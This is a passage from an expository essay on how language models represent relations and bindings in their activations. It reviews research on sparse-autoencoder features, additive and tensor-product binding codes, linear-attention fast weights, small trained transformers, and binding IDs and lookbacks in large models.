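If a vector can stand for "capital" in Rohweder and colleagues' formula, a model may have features for relations as well as for things. Deng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Composable Semantic Modules in Large Language Models*, found groups of features that behave this way in Gemma 2 2B, a small model from Google. They gave it prompts about the capital, currency or main language of ten countries and recorded the strongest SAE features in each layer. They then linked two features in neighbouring layers if their strengths across the prompt had a correlation above 0.9. After discarding features that are active in many kinds of text, they had around 70 connected groups, or components, per prompt.

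Only two or three components per prompt had much effect on the answer, and these usually corresponded to the country or the relation. They also varied little across prompts. The component for "language" was nearly the same whether the prompt was about China or Nigeria, and the component for China was identical in prompts about its capital and its currency.

Deng and colleagues then tested the components by switching some off and turning others up. When the prompt asked for China's capital, replacing the China component with the Nigeria component made the model answer "Abuja". Replacing the capital component with the language component instead produced "Mandarin". Changing the country worked 96% of the time, and changing the relation worked 92% of the time. Changing both at once worked 90% of the time, although the model gave the Russian currency correctly on only 11% of prompts.

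Most country components started in the first layer, while the relation components appeared only from layer 14 of 26 onwards. Neither type of component contains "Abuja", so the later layers must combine them to get the answer, as the modest version predicts. But the relation is also in the activations, where researchers can find, remove and replace it.

There is similar but weaker evidence for relations between words. In *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?*, Diera and Scherp (2026) trained probes to classify the relation between two words. In Llama 3.1 8B, the probes correctly identified up to 98% of antonyms and 74% of synonyms, and adding or removing a small set of SAE features reliably changed the probes' classifications. Diera and Scherp did not test whether the same features change the text the model generates.

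But a feature for a relation does not solve the binding problem. Each of Deng and colleagues' test questions named one country and one relation, so there was only one way to combine them. A prompt asking for the capital of China and the currency of Nigeria would activate the same four features ("China", "Nigeria", "capital" and "currency") as a prompt asking for the currency of China and the capital of Nigeria.

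## Codes for ordered pairs in a single activation vector

A plain sum of the features "China", "Nigeria", "capital" and "currency" doesn't show which country goes with which question. But a network can transform each feature according to its role before adding them, and a single activation can then hold an ordered pair. The simplest code of this type is additive matrix binding, Ax + By, which Wattenberg and Viégas list among their candidates.

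### Writing and reading a pair

To represent the ordered pair (x, y), the network multiplies x by one matrix and y by another, and adds the results:

r = Ax + By

Take the duck and the capybara, and suppose that activations have four numbers. Let "duck" be (1, 0, 0, 0) and "capybara" be (0, 1, 0, 0). A is for the animal on top and leaves its vector unchanged. B is for the animal underneath and exchanges the first two numbers with the last two. The two scenes are then

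duck on capybara: (1, 0, 0, 0) + (0, 0, 0, 1) = (1, 0, 0, 1)

capybara on duck: (0, 1, 0, 0) + (0, 0, 1, 0) = (0, 1, 1, 0)

whereas the plain sum is (1, 1, 0, 0) for both. To check whether the capybara is underneath in the first scene, multiply "capybara" by B and take the inner product with r, which gives 1. The same check for the duck gives 0.

This example reserves separate numbers for each role, but a network doesn't need to. Wattenberg and Viégas point out that A and B can be random orthogonal matrices, which change a vector's direction but not its length. In a space with many dimensions, the transformed features will almost certainly be nearly perpendicular to one another. This increases interference, because the same space now holds twice as many directions.

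*Representing Objects, Relations, and Sequences* (Gallant and Okaywe, 2013) uses random matrices in this way and estimates how many dimensions are needed to identify the members of a sum of random vectors correctly at least 98% of the time. The estimate is 899 dimensions for 20 vectors among 1,000 others, and about 6,900 for 100 among 100,000. The requirement grows in proportion to the number of items in the sum, but only logarithmically with the size of the vocabulary.

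The relation is in the activation, since the two scenes have different vectors, but one also needs the matrices A and B to read it. If B instead moved the first number to the last place and the second to the third, (1, 0, 0, 1) would mean a duck sitting on another duck.

In a transformer, an attention head multiplies what it copies by its output-value matrix, so it could add Ay to a position that already holds x. Wattenberg and Viégas warn that this parallel is inexact. A head's matrix passes on only a small part of the space, transformers also have nonlinear steps, and nothing guarantees that different heads' matrices keep roles apart. Still, this is the clearest case of what the modest version of the reply describes, where the activations hold a relation and the matrix needed to decode it is in the weights.

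### Echo features

An SAE trained on such activations would probably find two copies of every feature. Suppose the activations have the form x + Ay, where x and y are sparse sums drawn from the same m features. If A is random, the directions v₁, …, vₘ and Av₁, …, Avₘ are all nearly perpendicular, so the data look like sums of 2m unrelated features, and the dictionary would have 2m entries. Wattenberg and Viégas call these duplicates echo features. "Duck" would appear once for a duck on top and once for a duck underneath, and nothing in the dictionary would connect the two entries.

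This dictionary would pass the swap test for one duck and one capybara, because the two scenes activate different entries. It would also cover new pairs if each animal had appeared in each role. It would do worse on the statement test, because a researcher who looked at the examples that activated the two duck entries might well label both "duck" and lose the role.

If we knew the matrix A, we could multiply each direction by it, find the entry that matches the result, and so sort the 2m entries into m features with two roles each. Wattenberg and Viégas also suggest reversing the test. If a single linear transformation matched up many apparently redundant SAE features, that would be strong evidence that the network uses this kind of code.

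Echo features could also make it harder to change a model's behaviour by editing its activations. In a hypothetical example from Wattenberg and Viégas, a layer adds A times the previous token's vector to the current one. A probe for toxic content, trained on prompts that end in a harmless function word, might find only Av(toxic), the direction indicating that the previous word was toxic. Subtracting this direction would leave v(toxic) in place at words that are themselves toxic. A direction could therefore predict toxic text well but be a poor choice for preventing it.

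### Two pairs in one vector

The duck and the capybara needed role markers because either could be on top. "Alice lives in Paris" hardly needs them, since Paris can't live in Alice. The running example is difficult for a different reason, which is that it contains two pairs. If A marks residents and B marks homes, the first version is

A v(Alice) + B v(Paris) + A v(Bob) + B v(London)

and the swapped version has the same four terms. The vector records that Alice and Bob live somewhere and that Paris and London are where people live, but not who lives where. This is the "superposition catastrophe" of the red apple and green pear again. Adding dimensions would not help, because the two sums are exactly equal.

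The problem arises only if both pairs share one vector. A transformer could keep v(Paris) + A v(Alice) at the word "Paris" and v(London) + A v(Bob) at the word "London". *Cognitive Maps in Large Language Models* (2026) found additive codes for an entity's name and its role in most of the relational reasoning tasks it examined. Such codes avoid the problem if each entity has its own activation.

Gallant and Okaywe offer another way out, which is to add the words within each phrase and then give each phrase its own matrix. Applied to Alice and Bob, this gives

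M₁(v(Alice) + v(Paris)) + M₂(v(Bob) + v(London))

The matrices now mark which pair an item belongs to, and swapping the cities changes the vector. But the network needs a separate matrix for each pair it might have to hold at once. Checking whether Alice and Paris belong together requires testing each matrix separately and taking the best match, because adding the scores across matrices would bring the ambiguity back. Mentioning Bob before Alice would also produce a different vector for the same facts.

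### Binding with outer products

A more direct solution is to multiply the two vectors in each pair. The outer product xyᵀ is a table containing every number in x times every number in y. Let Alice be (1, 0), Bob (0, 1), Paris (1, 0) and London (0, 1). Adding the outer products for the two pairs in each version gives these tables:

| | First version: Paris | First version: London | Swapped version: Paris | Swapped version: London |
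|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Bob | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The first version gives the identity matrix, and the swapped version gives a different matrix. If we had added the people vectors and the city vectors separately, both versions would have given (1, 1) for the people and (1, 1) for the cities.

Multiplying the transpose of the table by Alice's vector gives her city. As with the associative memory for capitals, the result is exactly the vector for Paris if the people's vectors have length one and are perpendicular. *Basic Reasoning with Tensor Product Representations* (2016) explains that the vectors need only be linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others. In that case, Alice's vector is replaced in the multiplication by an "unbinding" vector, whose inner product is 1 with her own vector and 0 with everyone else's. A network that retrieved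 cities this way would have to produce these unbinding vectors, so reading the code would again depend on the weights.

The cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky proposed codes of this kind, called tensor product representations, in 1990. Philosophers have argued over whether "Alice" and "Paris" are constituents of such a product. Most applications multiply each item (the "filler") by a vector for its role, such as "subject" or "object", rather than by the other item. This does not necessarily solve the two-pair problem. For a fixed role, multiplying by the role vector is a linear operation on the filler, so it acts like one of the matrices in additive binding. If the only roles were "resident" and "home", the two versions of the running example would still have the same code. Multiplying Alice by Paris, as in the table above, avoids this.

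McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, tested whether ordinary networks learn codes made of fillers and roles. They fitted a formula of the form

W(Σ fᵢ ⊗ rᵢ) + b

to a network's activation vectors, where fᵢ is a filler, rᵢ is its role, ⊗ is the outer product, and W and b turn the result into a vector of the right size. They then replaced the network's own vector with the one from the formula, and checked whether the rest of the network still produced the correct output.

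The formula worked well for small networks trained to copy, reverse or interleave lists of letters. When each letter's role was its distance from both ends of the list, the average success rate was at least 97% in all 12 combinations of task and network design. A formula that gave every letter the same role, and so recorded only which letters were present, did poorly.

McCoy and colleagues also found codes of this form in seven large language models. In one set of tests, they examined the activation at the full stop after a list or sentence, where information about all the preceding words could accumulate. They could change the role of "clever" in "the clever doctor helped the lawyer" so that the network behaved as though the lawyer were the clever one. A formula fitted without any sentences that had "scientist" as the subject still worked on such sentences. This would be hard to explain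 if the network had a separate, unrelated feature for every combination of word and role.

This is good evidence that a single activation can hold ordered relations, but weaker evidence about the form of the code. McCoy and colleagues do not claim that networks multiply fillers by roles, and they acknowledge that a successful formula can contain more information than the vector it approximates. Their roles also specify some of the pairing, since "clever" is labelled as either the subject's adjective or the object's adjective. For Alice and Bob, the equivalent would be roles such as "first resident" and "first home", which contain the same information as Gallant and Okaywe's separate matrices.

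### What outer products cost

The outer product of two vectors with n numbers each has n² numbers. For a model whose activations have 2,048 dimensions, that is about 4.2 million, so the product can't fit in a single activation. Each further level of nesting multiplies the size again. *How to Build Marcus's Algebraic Mind* (2026) cites an estimate by the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus that a structure with five levels would need around ten million nodes. The paper concludes that the tensor product gets the algebra right but is too large to be practical.

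Several schemes therefore compress the table back to n numbers. One of them, circular convolution, divides the n² products into n groups and adds up each group. Another keeps only the table's diagonal, which amounts to multiplying the two vectors number by number. *Vector Symbolic Architectures answer Jackendoff's challenges for cognitive neuroscience* uses multiplication to bind a variable to its value, and retrieves the value by multiplying by the variable again. If all the numbers are 1 or −1, and ∘ stands for this multiplication, then

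x ∘ (x ∘ y + x′ ∘ y′) = y + x ∘ x′ ∘ y′

because x ∘ x is all ones. If x and y are Alice and Paris, and x′ and y′ are Bob and London, the answer is Paris plus a leftover term that resembles noise. In a long enough vector, Paris would still be the closest match among the known cities. The price of compression is that this noise grows with every pair. Multiplication also gives the same result in either order, so to distinguish a duck on a capybara from a capybara on a duck, one would first have to rearrange the numbers in one of the vectors.

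It isn't clear whether real networks use compressed outer products. Wattenberg and Viégas describe the evidence as mixed, with some signs of tensor-like codes in recurrent networks but largely negative results for CLIP, a model that matches images with captions.

### Dark matter

If a network did use such a code, an SAE would have difficulty with it. Let π be the fixed operation that compresses the table. Binding x = Σ aᵢvᵢ to y = Σ bⱼvⱼ then gives

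r = Σ aᵢbⱼ π(vᵢvⱼᵀ)

where the sum runs over every pair of features. A vocabulary of m features has become m² possible directions. The network would need only the original vectors and π to produce all of them, but an SAE would have to learn each direction separately, like any other composed feature, and most pairs would be too rare. Wattenberg and Viégas call information that standard methods would miss in this way "dark matter".

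Research on SAEs also uses "dark matter" in another sense, for the part of an activation that an SAE fails to reconstruct. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) found that about half of this error was a linear function of the original activation, and that the remainder seemed to contain fewer undiscovered features. Rare pairings could be part of the error, but an SAE can reconstruct activations badly for many other reasons, so the error alone is not evidence of hidden relations.

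Wattenberg and Viégas are also somewhat optimistic, because if the many directions come from a small vocabulary and a rule for combining it, researchers might be able to recover both. *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2026) does this for OthelloGPT, a transformer trained on records of moves in the board game Othello. Linear probes can read the state of the board from the model's activations with 99% accuracy. The probes use 192 directions, one for each of the three possible states (empty, the current player's piece or the opponent's) of each of the 64 squares.

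Lee and colleagues replaced this flat list with a vector for each square, a vector for each state and a linear map that turns an activation into a table binding squares to states. The new probe matched the old probe's 99% accuracy with 57.5% as many parameters. A standard compression method that ignored the distinction between squares and states was only 85% accurate with the same number of parameters as the new probe. The square vectors reflected the layout of the board, although the probe had no information about which squares were next to each other. About 60% of each square's nearest neighbours by vector were also its neighbours on the board.

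The researchers could alter which moves OthelloGPT predicted as legal by changing one entry in the table and translating the change back into an activation. They do not claim that the model stores the board as a table, and their method works only if one knows in advance which parts to look for. But it shows that 192 apparently separate features can have a much simpler structure that a list of them does not reveal.

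### Weights made while reading

Some language models do keep a full table of outer products, in a separate memory beside the activation vector. To see how, take the attention head described earlier and remove the softmax. For a query q, keys kⱼ and values vⱼ, the output is

Σ vⱼ(kⱼ · q) = (Σ vⱼkⱼᵀ)q = Mq

The left side compares the query with each key. The right side adds up the outer products of the values and keys to make a matrix M, then multiplies M by the query. The two sides are equal, so the head can discard the individual keys and values and keep only M, adding vkᵀ for each new token. Linear attention is based on this, and it uses fewer resources than ordinary attention on long texts because its memory doesn't grow.

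Suppose earlier layers have copied "Alice" to the position of "Paris" and "Bob" to the position of "London", so that the keys at those positions represent the people and the values represent the cities. M is then the running example's table with its rows and columns swapped, and a query about Alice returns "Paris". M has the same form as the associative memory for countries and capitals, but training builds that matrix once, while the model builds M again for each prompt.

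*Linear Transformers Are Secretly Fast Weight Programmers* (Schlag, Irie and Schmidhuber, 2021) pointed out that this is an old idea. In 1981 the neuroscientist Christoph von der Malsburg proposed that a network's connections should have a fast-changing, context-dependent part in addition to their usual slow-changing strengths. A decade later Jürgen Schmidhuber designed networks that could learn to make such changes. A "slow" network, with weights fixed after training, produces pairs of vectors whose outer products become the "fast weights" of another network. In linear attention, the slow weights are the matrices that produce queries, keys and values, and M holds the fast weights.

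The equivalence also reveals a limit on M. If keys have d dimensions, at most d of them can be perpendicular, so a head that stores more than d pairs will start to mix up their values. Ordinary attention avoids this limit by storing every key and value separately and using softmax to pick sharply among them. Schlag and colleagues proposed a better rule for updating M:

M_new = M + β(v − Mk)kᵀ

The head looks up what M returns for the key k and writes only the difference between that and the new value v, scaled by a number β between 0 and 1 that the model computes for each token. If M stores Paris for Alice and the text then says that she has moved to Rome, the original rule would leave M returning a mixture of Paris and Rome. With β = 1 and a key of length one, the new rule replaces Paris with Rome.

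Some large models now use descendants of this rule. The 397-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model uses one of them, Gated DeltaNet, in 45 of its 60 layers, according to Qwen's model card. The memory matrices are large compared with an activation. In the experiments in *Gated DeltaNet-2* (2026), each layer's memory has 262,144 numbers, 128 times as many as the activation at one token.

M depends on the prompt, so it belongs with the activations for the same reason attention patterns do. This is partly a matter of definition, however. Irie and Gershman (2025), in *Fast weight programming and linear transformers*, describe such matrices both as connection strengths that change over time and as short-term memory. A defender of the strong version could argue that the relation between Alice and Paris is in the weights, because M acts on the query exactly as a weight matrix would.

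The feature list that critics target does no better here, because SAEs normally decompose activations that do not include the matrix M. After "Alice's city is", an SAE might find "Paris" because the head has just retrieved it, but the pairings of Alice with Paris and Bob with London would be in M, which the SAE never received as input.

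## Small transformers trained to keep pairs apart

A network will not necessarily learn a particular code just because that code could hold a pairing. It is hard to find out which codes large models use because so many heads and neurons could be involved. Several researchers have therefore trained very small networks on tasks that require pairing and tried to work out the whole mechanism.

### A transformer with four attention heads

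The transformer in *Additive Relational Bindings in Transformers* has two layers, with two attention heads in each and no MLPs. Its prompts consist of five to eight facts followed by a question. With words in place of the arbitrary tokens, and only three facts, a prompt would look like this:

Alice lives Paris, Bob lives London, Alice works Rome, lives Alice ?

The answer is "Paris". Finding it requires both the name and the relation, since Alice and "lives" each appear in two facts. *Investigating Relational Composition*, a fuller account by one of the researchers, explains that the question reverses the facts' order, putting the relation before the name, because the model might otherwise have solved the task by continuing a repeated pattern, as an induction head does. After training on 16 million examples, the model answered every test prompt correctly.

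The model gathers each fact at the comma that follows it. Before the first layer, the activation at a comma contains nothing about the fact. A linear probe identified the city from it 1.13% of the time, about chance for 100 possible answers. One of the two heads in the first layer then copies the person and the relation, which the researchers call the address, to the comma. The other copies the city, which they call the payload. Probes on the address head's output identified the combination of person and relation every time but could not identify the city. Probes on the payload head's output identified the city every time.

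The model could have learned an arbitrary address for each combination, with nothing in common between "Alice lives" and "Alice works". To check, the researchers averaged the address vectors for each of 1,000 combinations and fitted the formula

address(person, relation) ≈ μ + u(person) + v(relation)

where μ is the same for every address. This accounted for 99.8% of the variance between the averages. If the 1,000 combinations come from 100 people and 10 relations, as the numbers suggest, 110 vectors and a constant do nearly all the work of 1,000 separate addresses. An additive address should also suit combinations that were missing from the training data. But 16 million examples presumably covered all 1,000 many times over, so the fit alone doesn't show that the model would pass the new-pairs test.

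### Working the retrieval by hand

The second layer has to find the comma whose address matches the question. Let a, b, l and w be vectors for "Alice", "Bob", "lives" and "works", each of length one and all perpendicular. Leave out μ, and suppose that the query is simply a + l. Its score with the address of the first fact is

(a + l)·(a + l) = a·a + l·l = 2

because a·l is zero. Bob's address shares only "lives" with the query, so its score is 1, and so is the score of Alice's workplace, which shares only "Alice". Softmax turns the scores into shares of attention:

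| Fact | Address | Payload | Score | Share | Share if scores are multiplied by 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice lives Paris | a + l | Paris | 2 | 0.58 | 0.987 |
| Bob lives London | b + l | London | 1 | 0.21 | 0.007 |
| Alice works Rome | a + w | Rome | 1 | 0.21 | 0.007 |

With the original scores, the head would return a blend only 58% Paris. Multiplying the scores by 5 makes the blend almost entirely Paris, and training can do this by making the weights in W_Q or W_K larger.

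The trained model separates the facts even more sharply. Both heads in the second layer gave the correct comma the highest score on every test prompt, on average about 103 above the highest-scoring wrong comma. Attention heads normally divide their scores by the square root of their number of dimensions. If each head has 128, half of the model's 256, the gap shrinks to about 9, which still gives the correct comma around 9,000 times as much attention as the highest-scoring wrong one. The researchers also compared one head's queries with the other head's keys. These scores picked out the correct comma about as often as chance, so the address is useful only to a head whose W_Q and W_K fit together.

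Addition works here because each fact has its own comma, so no vector has to hold two pairs. But an additive address is weak against partial matches. "Bob works" matches none of the three facts fully but half-matches two of them, so the head in the example would return an equal mixture of London and Rome.

### Swapping the cities

If the facts become "Alice lives London, Bob lives Paris, Alice works Rome", the three addresses stay the same, so the scores are still 2, 1 and 1, and the head still reads almost entirely from the first comma. The payload there is now "London", so the answer changes.

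The weights and the second layer's attention pattern are the same for both versions, and only the activations that the head copies differ at this stage. This is awkward for anyone who defends the strong version and counts attention patterns as part of the circuit.

The same swapped facts could also be written in another order, as "Bob lives Paris, Alice lives London, Alice works Rome". Here the payloads are in their original places but the first two addresses are swapped, so the head reads from the second comma instead. A change in who lives where can therefore appear as a change in what the head copies or in where it copies from, depending on the order of the facts. In both cases, the model represents Alice's home by keeping her address and "London" at the same comma.

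A list of features by position again passes the swap test, and with one fact at each comma, it also nearly specifies the relation. But the list does not show that the model treats features at the same comma as belonging together, or that it uses the name and relation to look up the city. Showing this requires the circuit, as the modest version of the reply holds.

The researchers also tested whether the model depends on the addresses. They put an address that matched the question at the comma of a different fact, without moving any payloads. The model no longer clearly favoured either answer. In the worked example, the same change would make Bob's address a + l, so the first two facts would both score 2 and the head would return about half Paris and half London. When the researchers also corrupted the original address, the model switched to the other fact's answer. The difference between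 the two answers' logits, the raw scores that softmax turns into probabilities, went from 24.46 in favour of the original answer to 24.49 in favour of the other.

### What the sparse autoencoders recovered

The researchers trained SAEs on the address head's output and on the residual stream after the first layer, both at the commas. Each SAE had 1,024 features and used about eight at a time. The reconstructions captured at least 99.7% of the variance, and the model still answered every question correctly when it used them.

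The individual features were less satisfactory. For each person, relation, city and address, the researchers found the SAE feature that identified it best and calculated an F1 score,

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

where P is the fraction of the feature's activations that are correct and R is the fraction of the relevant cases in which it is active. A perfect feature scores 1. The averages are in the table below, beside the scores one would expect from an ideal factored dictionary, with exactly one feature for each person, relation and city.

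| Activations | What the feature should identify | Average best F1 | Ideal factored dictionary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Address head | Person | 0.585 | 1 |
| Address head | Relation | 0.778 | 1 |
| Residual stream | City | 0.958 | 1 |
| Residual stream | Person and relation together | 0.195 | 0.18 |

The SAEs scored only 0.195 for complete addresses, although a linear probe on the same activations identified them every time. *Additive Relational Bindings in Transformers* stresses that the SAEs did not recover the addresses as clean individual features. But if an address is a sum of two vectors, there is no reason to expect a feature for each address. In an ideal dictionary with separate features for people and relations, the best feature for "Alice lives" would be "Alice". It would be active every time Alice's home came up, so recall would be 1. With ten equally common relations, only a tenth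 of its activations would be about her home, so precision would be 0.1 and F1 would be 0.18. The SAEs' 0.195 is therefore about what this ideal dictionary would have scored.

The score of 0.585 for people is better evidence of a problem, because the address contains a separate vector for each person and the SAE should have been able to find it. The settings may still be partly responsible. The SAE had 1,024 features to describe about 110 directions, and could use eight at once where two would have been enough, so it could have split one person across several features. If it had two features for Alice, each active for five of her ten relations and for nobody else, each would score only 0.67. A smaller dictionary might do better.

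*Investigating Relational Composition* calls this a small example of the "dark matter" concern, not a full case of it. That seems right, since the model could still answer every question from the reconstructions. The coefficients at a comma, taken together, must therefore contain the address, although a researcher reading features one at a time could easily miss it.

### Order encoded by strength

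The address model uses different directions for a fact's different parts. *Order by Scale* describes another small attention-only transformer, which records the order of items by how strongly each one is present. To see how this could work, suppose that an attention head gives 0.7 of its attention to the first of two tokens and 0.3 to the second. Then the two possible orders of x and y are

x then y: 0.7x + 0.3y

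y then x: 0.3x + 0.7y

A later layer can recover the order from the vectors' relative strengths. The model doesn't need a matrix for each role, because softmax has already produced unequal shares. Only the ratio between the strengths matters, which suits transformers because most of them rescale the whole activation before each layer and so lose its overall size.

A code like this complicates the binding critique. A list of only the active features would fail the swap test, because the same two features are active for both orders. But a feature list also gives strengths, and with those even a pooled list would pass. The reader still has to know that the strengths represent order. Someone who read 0.7 as "strongly x" and 0.3 as "weakly y" would miss the relation.

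The code also becomes fragile when there is more than one pair. Like one matrix for each role, one strength for residents and another for homes would not show who lives where. Four different strengths would solve this, for instance 0.4 for Alice, 0.3 for Paris, 0.2 for Bob and 0.1 for London, with the two strongest items forming one pair. But a small error in the strengths could then pair someone with the wrong city.

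*Sparse Autoencoders Can Learn Graded Latents for Relational Composition* trained SAEs on a model of this type, whose task was to copy two tokens in order. In one SAE, a single feature tracked how much more attention the model paid to the first token than to the second, with a correlation of 0.807. For 98% of the features, the absolute correlation was below 0.004. When the researchers scaled this feature up or down, the model swapped 49.8% of its outputs overall, and 77.8% of those for which the feature was active. The feature's value carried the order, so a researcher who checked only when the feature was active could have missed this. An SAE can therefore capture a relation in a single feature, although these figures come from one SAE and the feature did not control every output.

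### What small models leave open

Each of these networks shows that training can produce a particular code, but not how often it does. Which code a network learns depends partly on how many dimensions it has. *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations* (2024) trained networks that read one token at a time to memorise a sequence and repeat it. The smallest, with 48 or 64 dimensions, always recorded each token's position by the size of its vector. Networks with 128 or more dimensions learned to give each position its own set of directions.

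The size of an attention head also affects whether it keeps the parts of an address separate. In *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026) trained a single attention head to find one of 16 payloads using a two-part address. They built the address into the data themselves by adding the two parts together, then looked for the parts in the head's queries and keys. When the head had enough dimensions for both parts, it kept them apart, and swapping both parts between two positions moved all the attention from one position to the other. When the head was too small, it blended the parts but still found the correct payload 99% of the time if the parts were made of discrete values. So a model can retrieve pairings reliably without keeping the parts of the address separate. The four-head transformer's address needs about 110 dimensions,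 and the head that writes it probably has 128, which is enough. A large language model has far more people and relations to represent, and its heads are not much bigger.

Li and Webb (2026) found in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* that training data matters too. They used prompts such as "Alice friendly Bob tall Bob", where the answer is "tall". Their transformers learned to give each person and the matching attribute a shared label, whatever the words were. When any token could be a person or an attribute in training, exchanging the labels made the model give the other person's attribute every time. This fell to 44% of the time when each token had a fixed role, and to 23% with a vocabulary of just five tokens.

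Ordinary language is closer to fixed roles, since Alice is nearly always the resident and Paris the home. However, Li and Webb ran their fixed-role tests on prompts with the roles reversed, as if Paris lived in Alice, so the 44% may underestimate how well those models bind words in their usual roles.

Li and Webb also trained a plain MLP on the same task, and exchanging the labels worked every time there too. An MLP has no attention, so it cannot retrieve the attribute by a query-key match, and the researchers don't know what it does instead. Networks with similar codes in their activations can therefore use quite different circuits, so finding shared labels in a large model would not show that it retrieves pairings as a small transformer does.

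In a related task about abstract patterns, Li and Webb's transformers reproduced only part of a mechanism found in large language models. They developed similar heads for inferring a rule from an example but applied the rule differently.

The toy tasks are also much more regular than natural language. In the four-head transformer's prompts, every fact has the same form and ends with a comma, where the model can assemble it. The sentence "Paris, where Alice grew up, is now Bob's home" has no such place for each fact, and a model has to parse the grammar before it can build an address. The researchers also knew from the start which variables to look for, because they had designed the task around them. Large models may use more than one method. *Mixing Mechanisms* (2025) distinguishes three by which they retrieve a pairing from a prompt.

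## How large language models retrieve pairings from a prompt

Researchers usually use activation patching to find out how a large language model retrieves pairings. They run the model on two prompts, copy some activations from one run into the other, and see how the answer changes. If copying one activation makes the model answer that Alice lives in London, that activation helps determine which city the model pairs with Alice. A probe can't show this on its own, because it may recover information that the model never uses.

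### Binding IDs

*How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?* (Feng and Steinhardt, 2023) applied this method mainly to LLaMA-30B. In a typical prompt, Alice lives in the capital of France, Bob lives in the capital of Thailand, and the question is which city one of them lives in.

They proposed that the model gives both members of a pair a matching label, a binding ID, and adds it to the activations at the two words. For the running example, the activations would be

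Alice: v(Alice) + p₁, Paris: v(Paris) + q₁

Bob: v(Bob) + p₂, London: v(London) + q₂

The labels for people (p) and places (q) are different vectors, but later layers match p₁ with q₁ and p₂ with q₂. When a question mentions Alice, the model retrieves the city whose label matches hers.

Feng and Steinhardt estimated the difference between two labels, since the labels can't be observed on their own. They averaged the activations at the first and second places over 500 samples, so that the particular countries cancelled out, and subtracted the first average from the second to get q₂ − q₁. Adding this vector at the first place and subtracting it at the second should exchange the countries' labels. Accuracy fell from 99% to 0% on questions about the first person, and from 100% to 3% on questions about the second. Because there were only two cities to choose from, this means the model nearly always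 gave the other person's city. Exchanging the people's labels had the same effect. Exchanging both sets of labels made them match again, and accuracy returned to at least 97%. Random vectors of the same length made almost no difference.

Swapped prompts must leave different activations, and this experiment shows one form that the difference takes.

A list by position that included binding IDs as features would pass the swap test without relying on English grammar, because "Paris" would have the first label in one version and the second in the other. A pooled list would still fail, since both versions contain the same people, cities and labels.

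However, the labels do not specify the relation. Feng and Steinhardt took labels from prompts about which foods people like and used them in prompts about capitals. With three pairs to distinguish, accuracy was 80%, compared with 88% for the capital prompts' own labels and about 30% with the labels removed. A label that works for both "likes" and "lives in" marks two items as belonging together but does not specify how they are related, so it fails the statement test.

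A language model can also combine the two items of a pair in one place, which Feng and Steinhardt call direct binding. They gave a different model, Tulu-13B, multiple-choice questions in which the letters A and C stood for "Positive" and "Negative", and swapped the letters between two prompts. If the model used binding IDs, the activations at the end of each option would contain only the option and its place in the list, which were the same in both prompts, so copying those activations from one prompt to the other would not change the answers. But copying them changed almost all the answers, which showed that the model had already combined each letter with its option there.

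### A circuit for finding objects in boxes

Binding IDs describe what is in the activations but leave open which heads use them. Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, looked for the heads in Llama-7B. Their prompts listed the contents of seven boxes, such as "the apple is in Box F", and ended with "Box F contains the". To find the circuit, they replaced the signal that one head sends to another with the signal from a prompt with random contents, and kept the connections whose loss did most damage to the right answer. This left 72 heads in four groups:

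1. "Structure reader" heads work at the first mention of Box F and collect information from the words around it.
2. "Position detector" heads work at the second mention of Box F and copy this information from the first.
3. "Position transmitter" heads carry it to the last word of the prompt.
4. "Value fetcher" heads, also at the last word, use it to form their queries. They attend to "apple" and copy it into the output.

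The information passed between the middle groups is mainly the object's place in the list. Suppose one prompt asks about the third box and another, with different boxes and objects, asks about the first. Copying the position heads' outputs from the first prompt into the second should make the model name the second prompt's third object, which answers neither question. About 70% of the heads in each of the two position groups carried this positional information, while all the value fetchers carried the object itself.

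With every attention head except these 72 fixed at its average output, the model answered 66% of the questions correctly, the same as the whole model. With random sets of 72 heads, it got almost none right. But the researchers left all the MLPs running, so the circuit doesn't fully explain how the model retrieves pairings. They also couldn't confirm the role of the structure readers by intervention, and named these heads after the words the heads attend to.

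Feng and Steinhardt also found that exchanging the apparent positions of the two people in the prompt hardly changed the answers. They could make this exchange because the models they studied apply position information inside every attention layer. The finding probably doesn't conflict with the results above, because by the time the model answers, the activations already encode the pair's number, something like "second pair", and changing an activation's apparent position doesn't erase that number.

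### Lookbacks

*Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) traced how models use these order numbers, which the paper calls ordering IDs. In the paper's stories, two people each fill a container. For example, Bob fills the first with beer, Carla fills the second with coffee, and the question is what Carla believes the second contains.

Prakash and colleagues found a recurring pattern, the lookback, in which the model copies one piece of information to two places. One copy is an address, stored beside a payload, as in the small transformer with four heads. The other is a pointer, placed at the word where the model needs the payload, and it produces the query that matches the address. They suggest that this suits a model that processes a story before the question appears.

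The model answers the question about Carla with two lookbacks. At the word "coffee", it stores the order numbers of the person and the container as an address, and the order number of the drink as the payload. After reading the question, it uses pointers to Carla and her container to fetch the payload, "second drink", which is the first lookback. In the second, it uses "second drink" as a pointer to fetch the word "coffee".

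The best evidence for the second lookback comes from copying the activation at the end of the prompt. The researchers wrote another story with the people and containers in the opposite order and with new drinks, so that the correct answer was "tea", the first drink mentioned. Copying the final activation from this story into the original after layer 56 of Llama-3-70B changed the answer from "coffee" to "tea". Copying it between layers 34 and 52 changed the answer to "beer", which was the first drink in the original story but not the correct answer to either question. In those layers, the activation must have contained something like "first drink", which the model then looked up in the original story. The result was consistent across the 80 cases tested.

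If a model answers questions about Alice and Bob this way, the pointer at the end of the prompt would be "first city" in both versions of the running example, because Alice's city comes first in both. For several layers, a list of the features at that position could therefore be the same whether the answer is "Paris" or "London". The difference would be earlier in the prompt, at the cities themselves.

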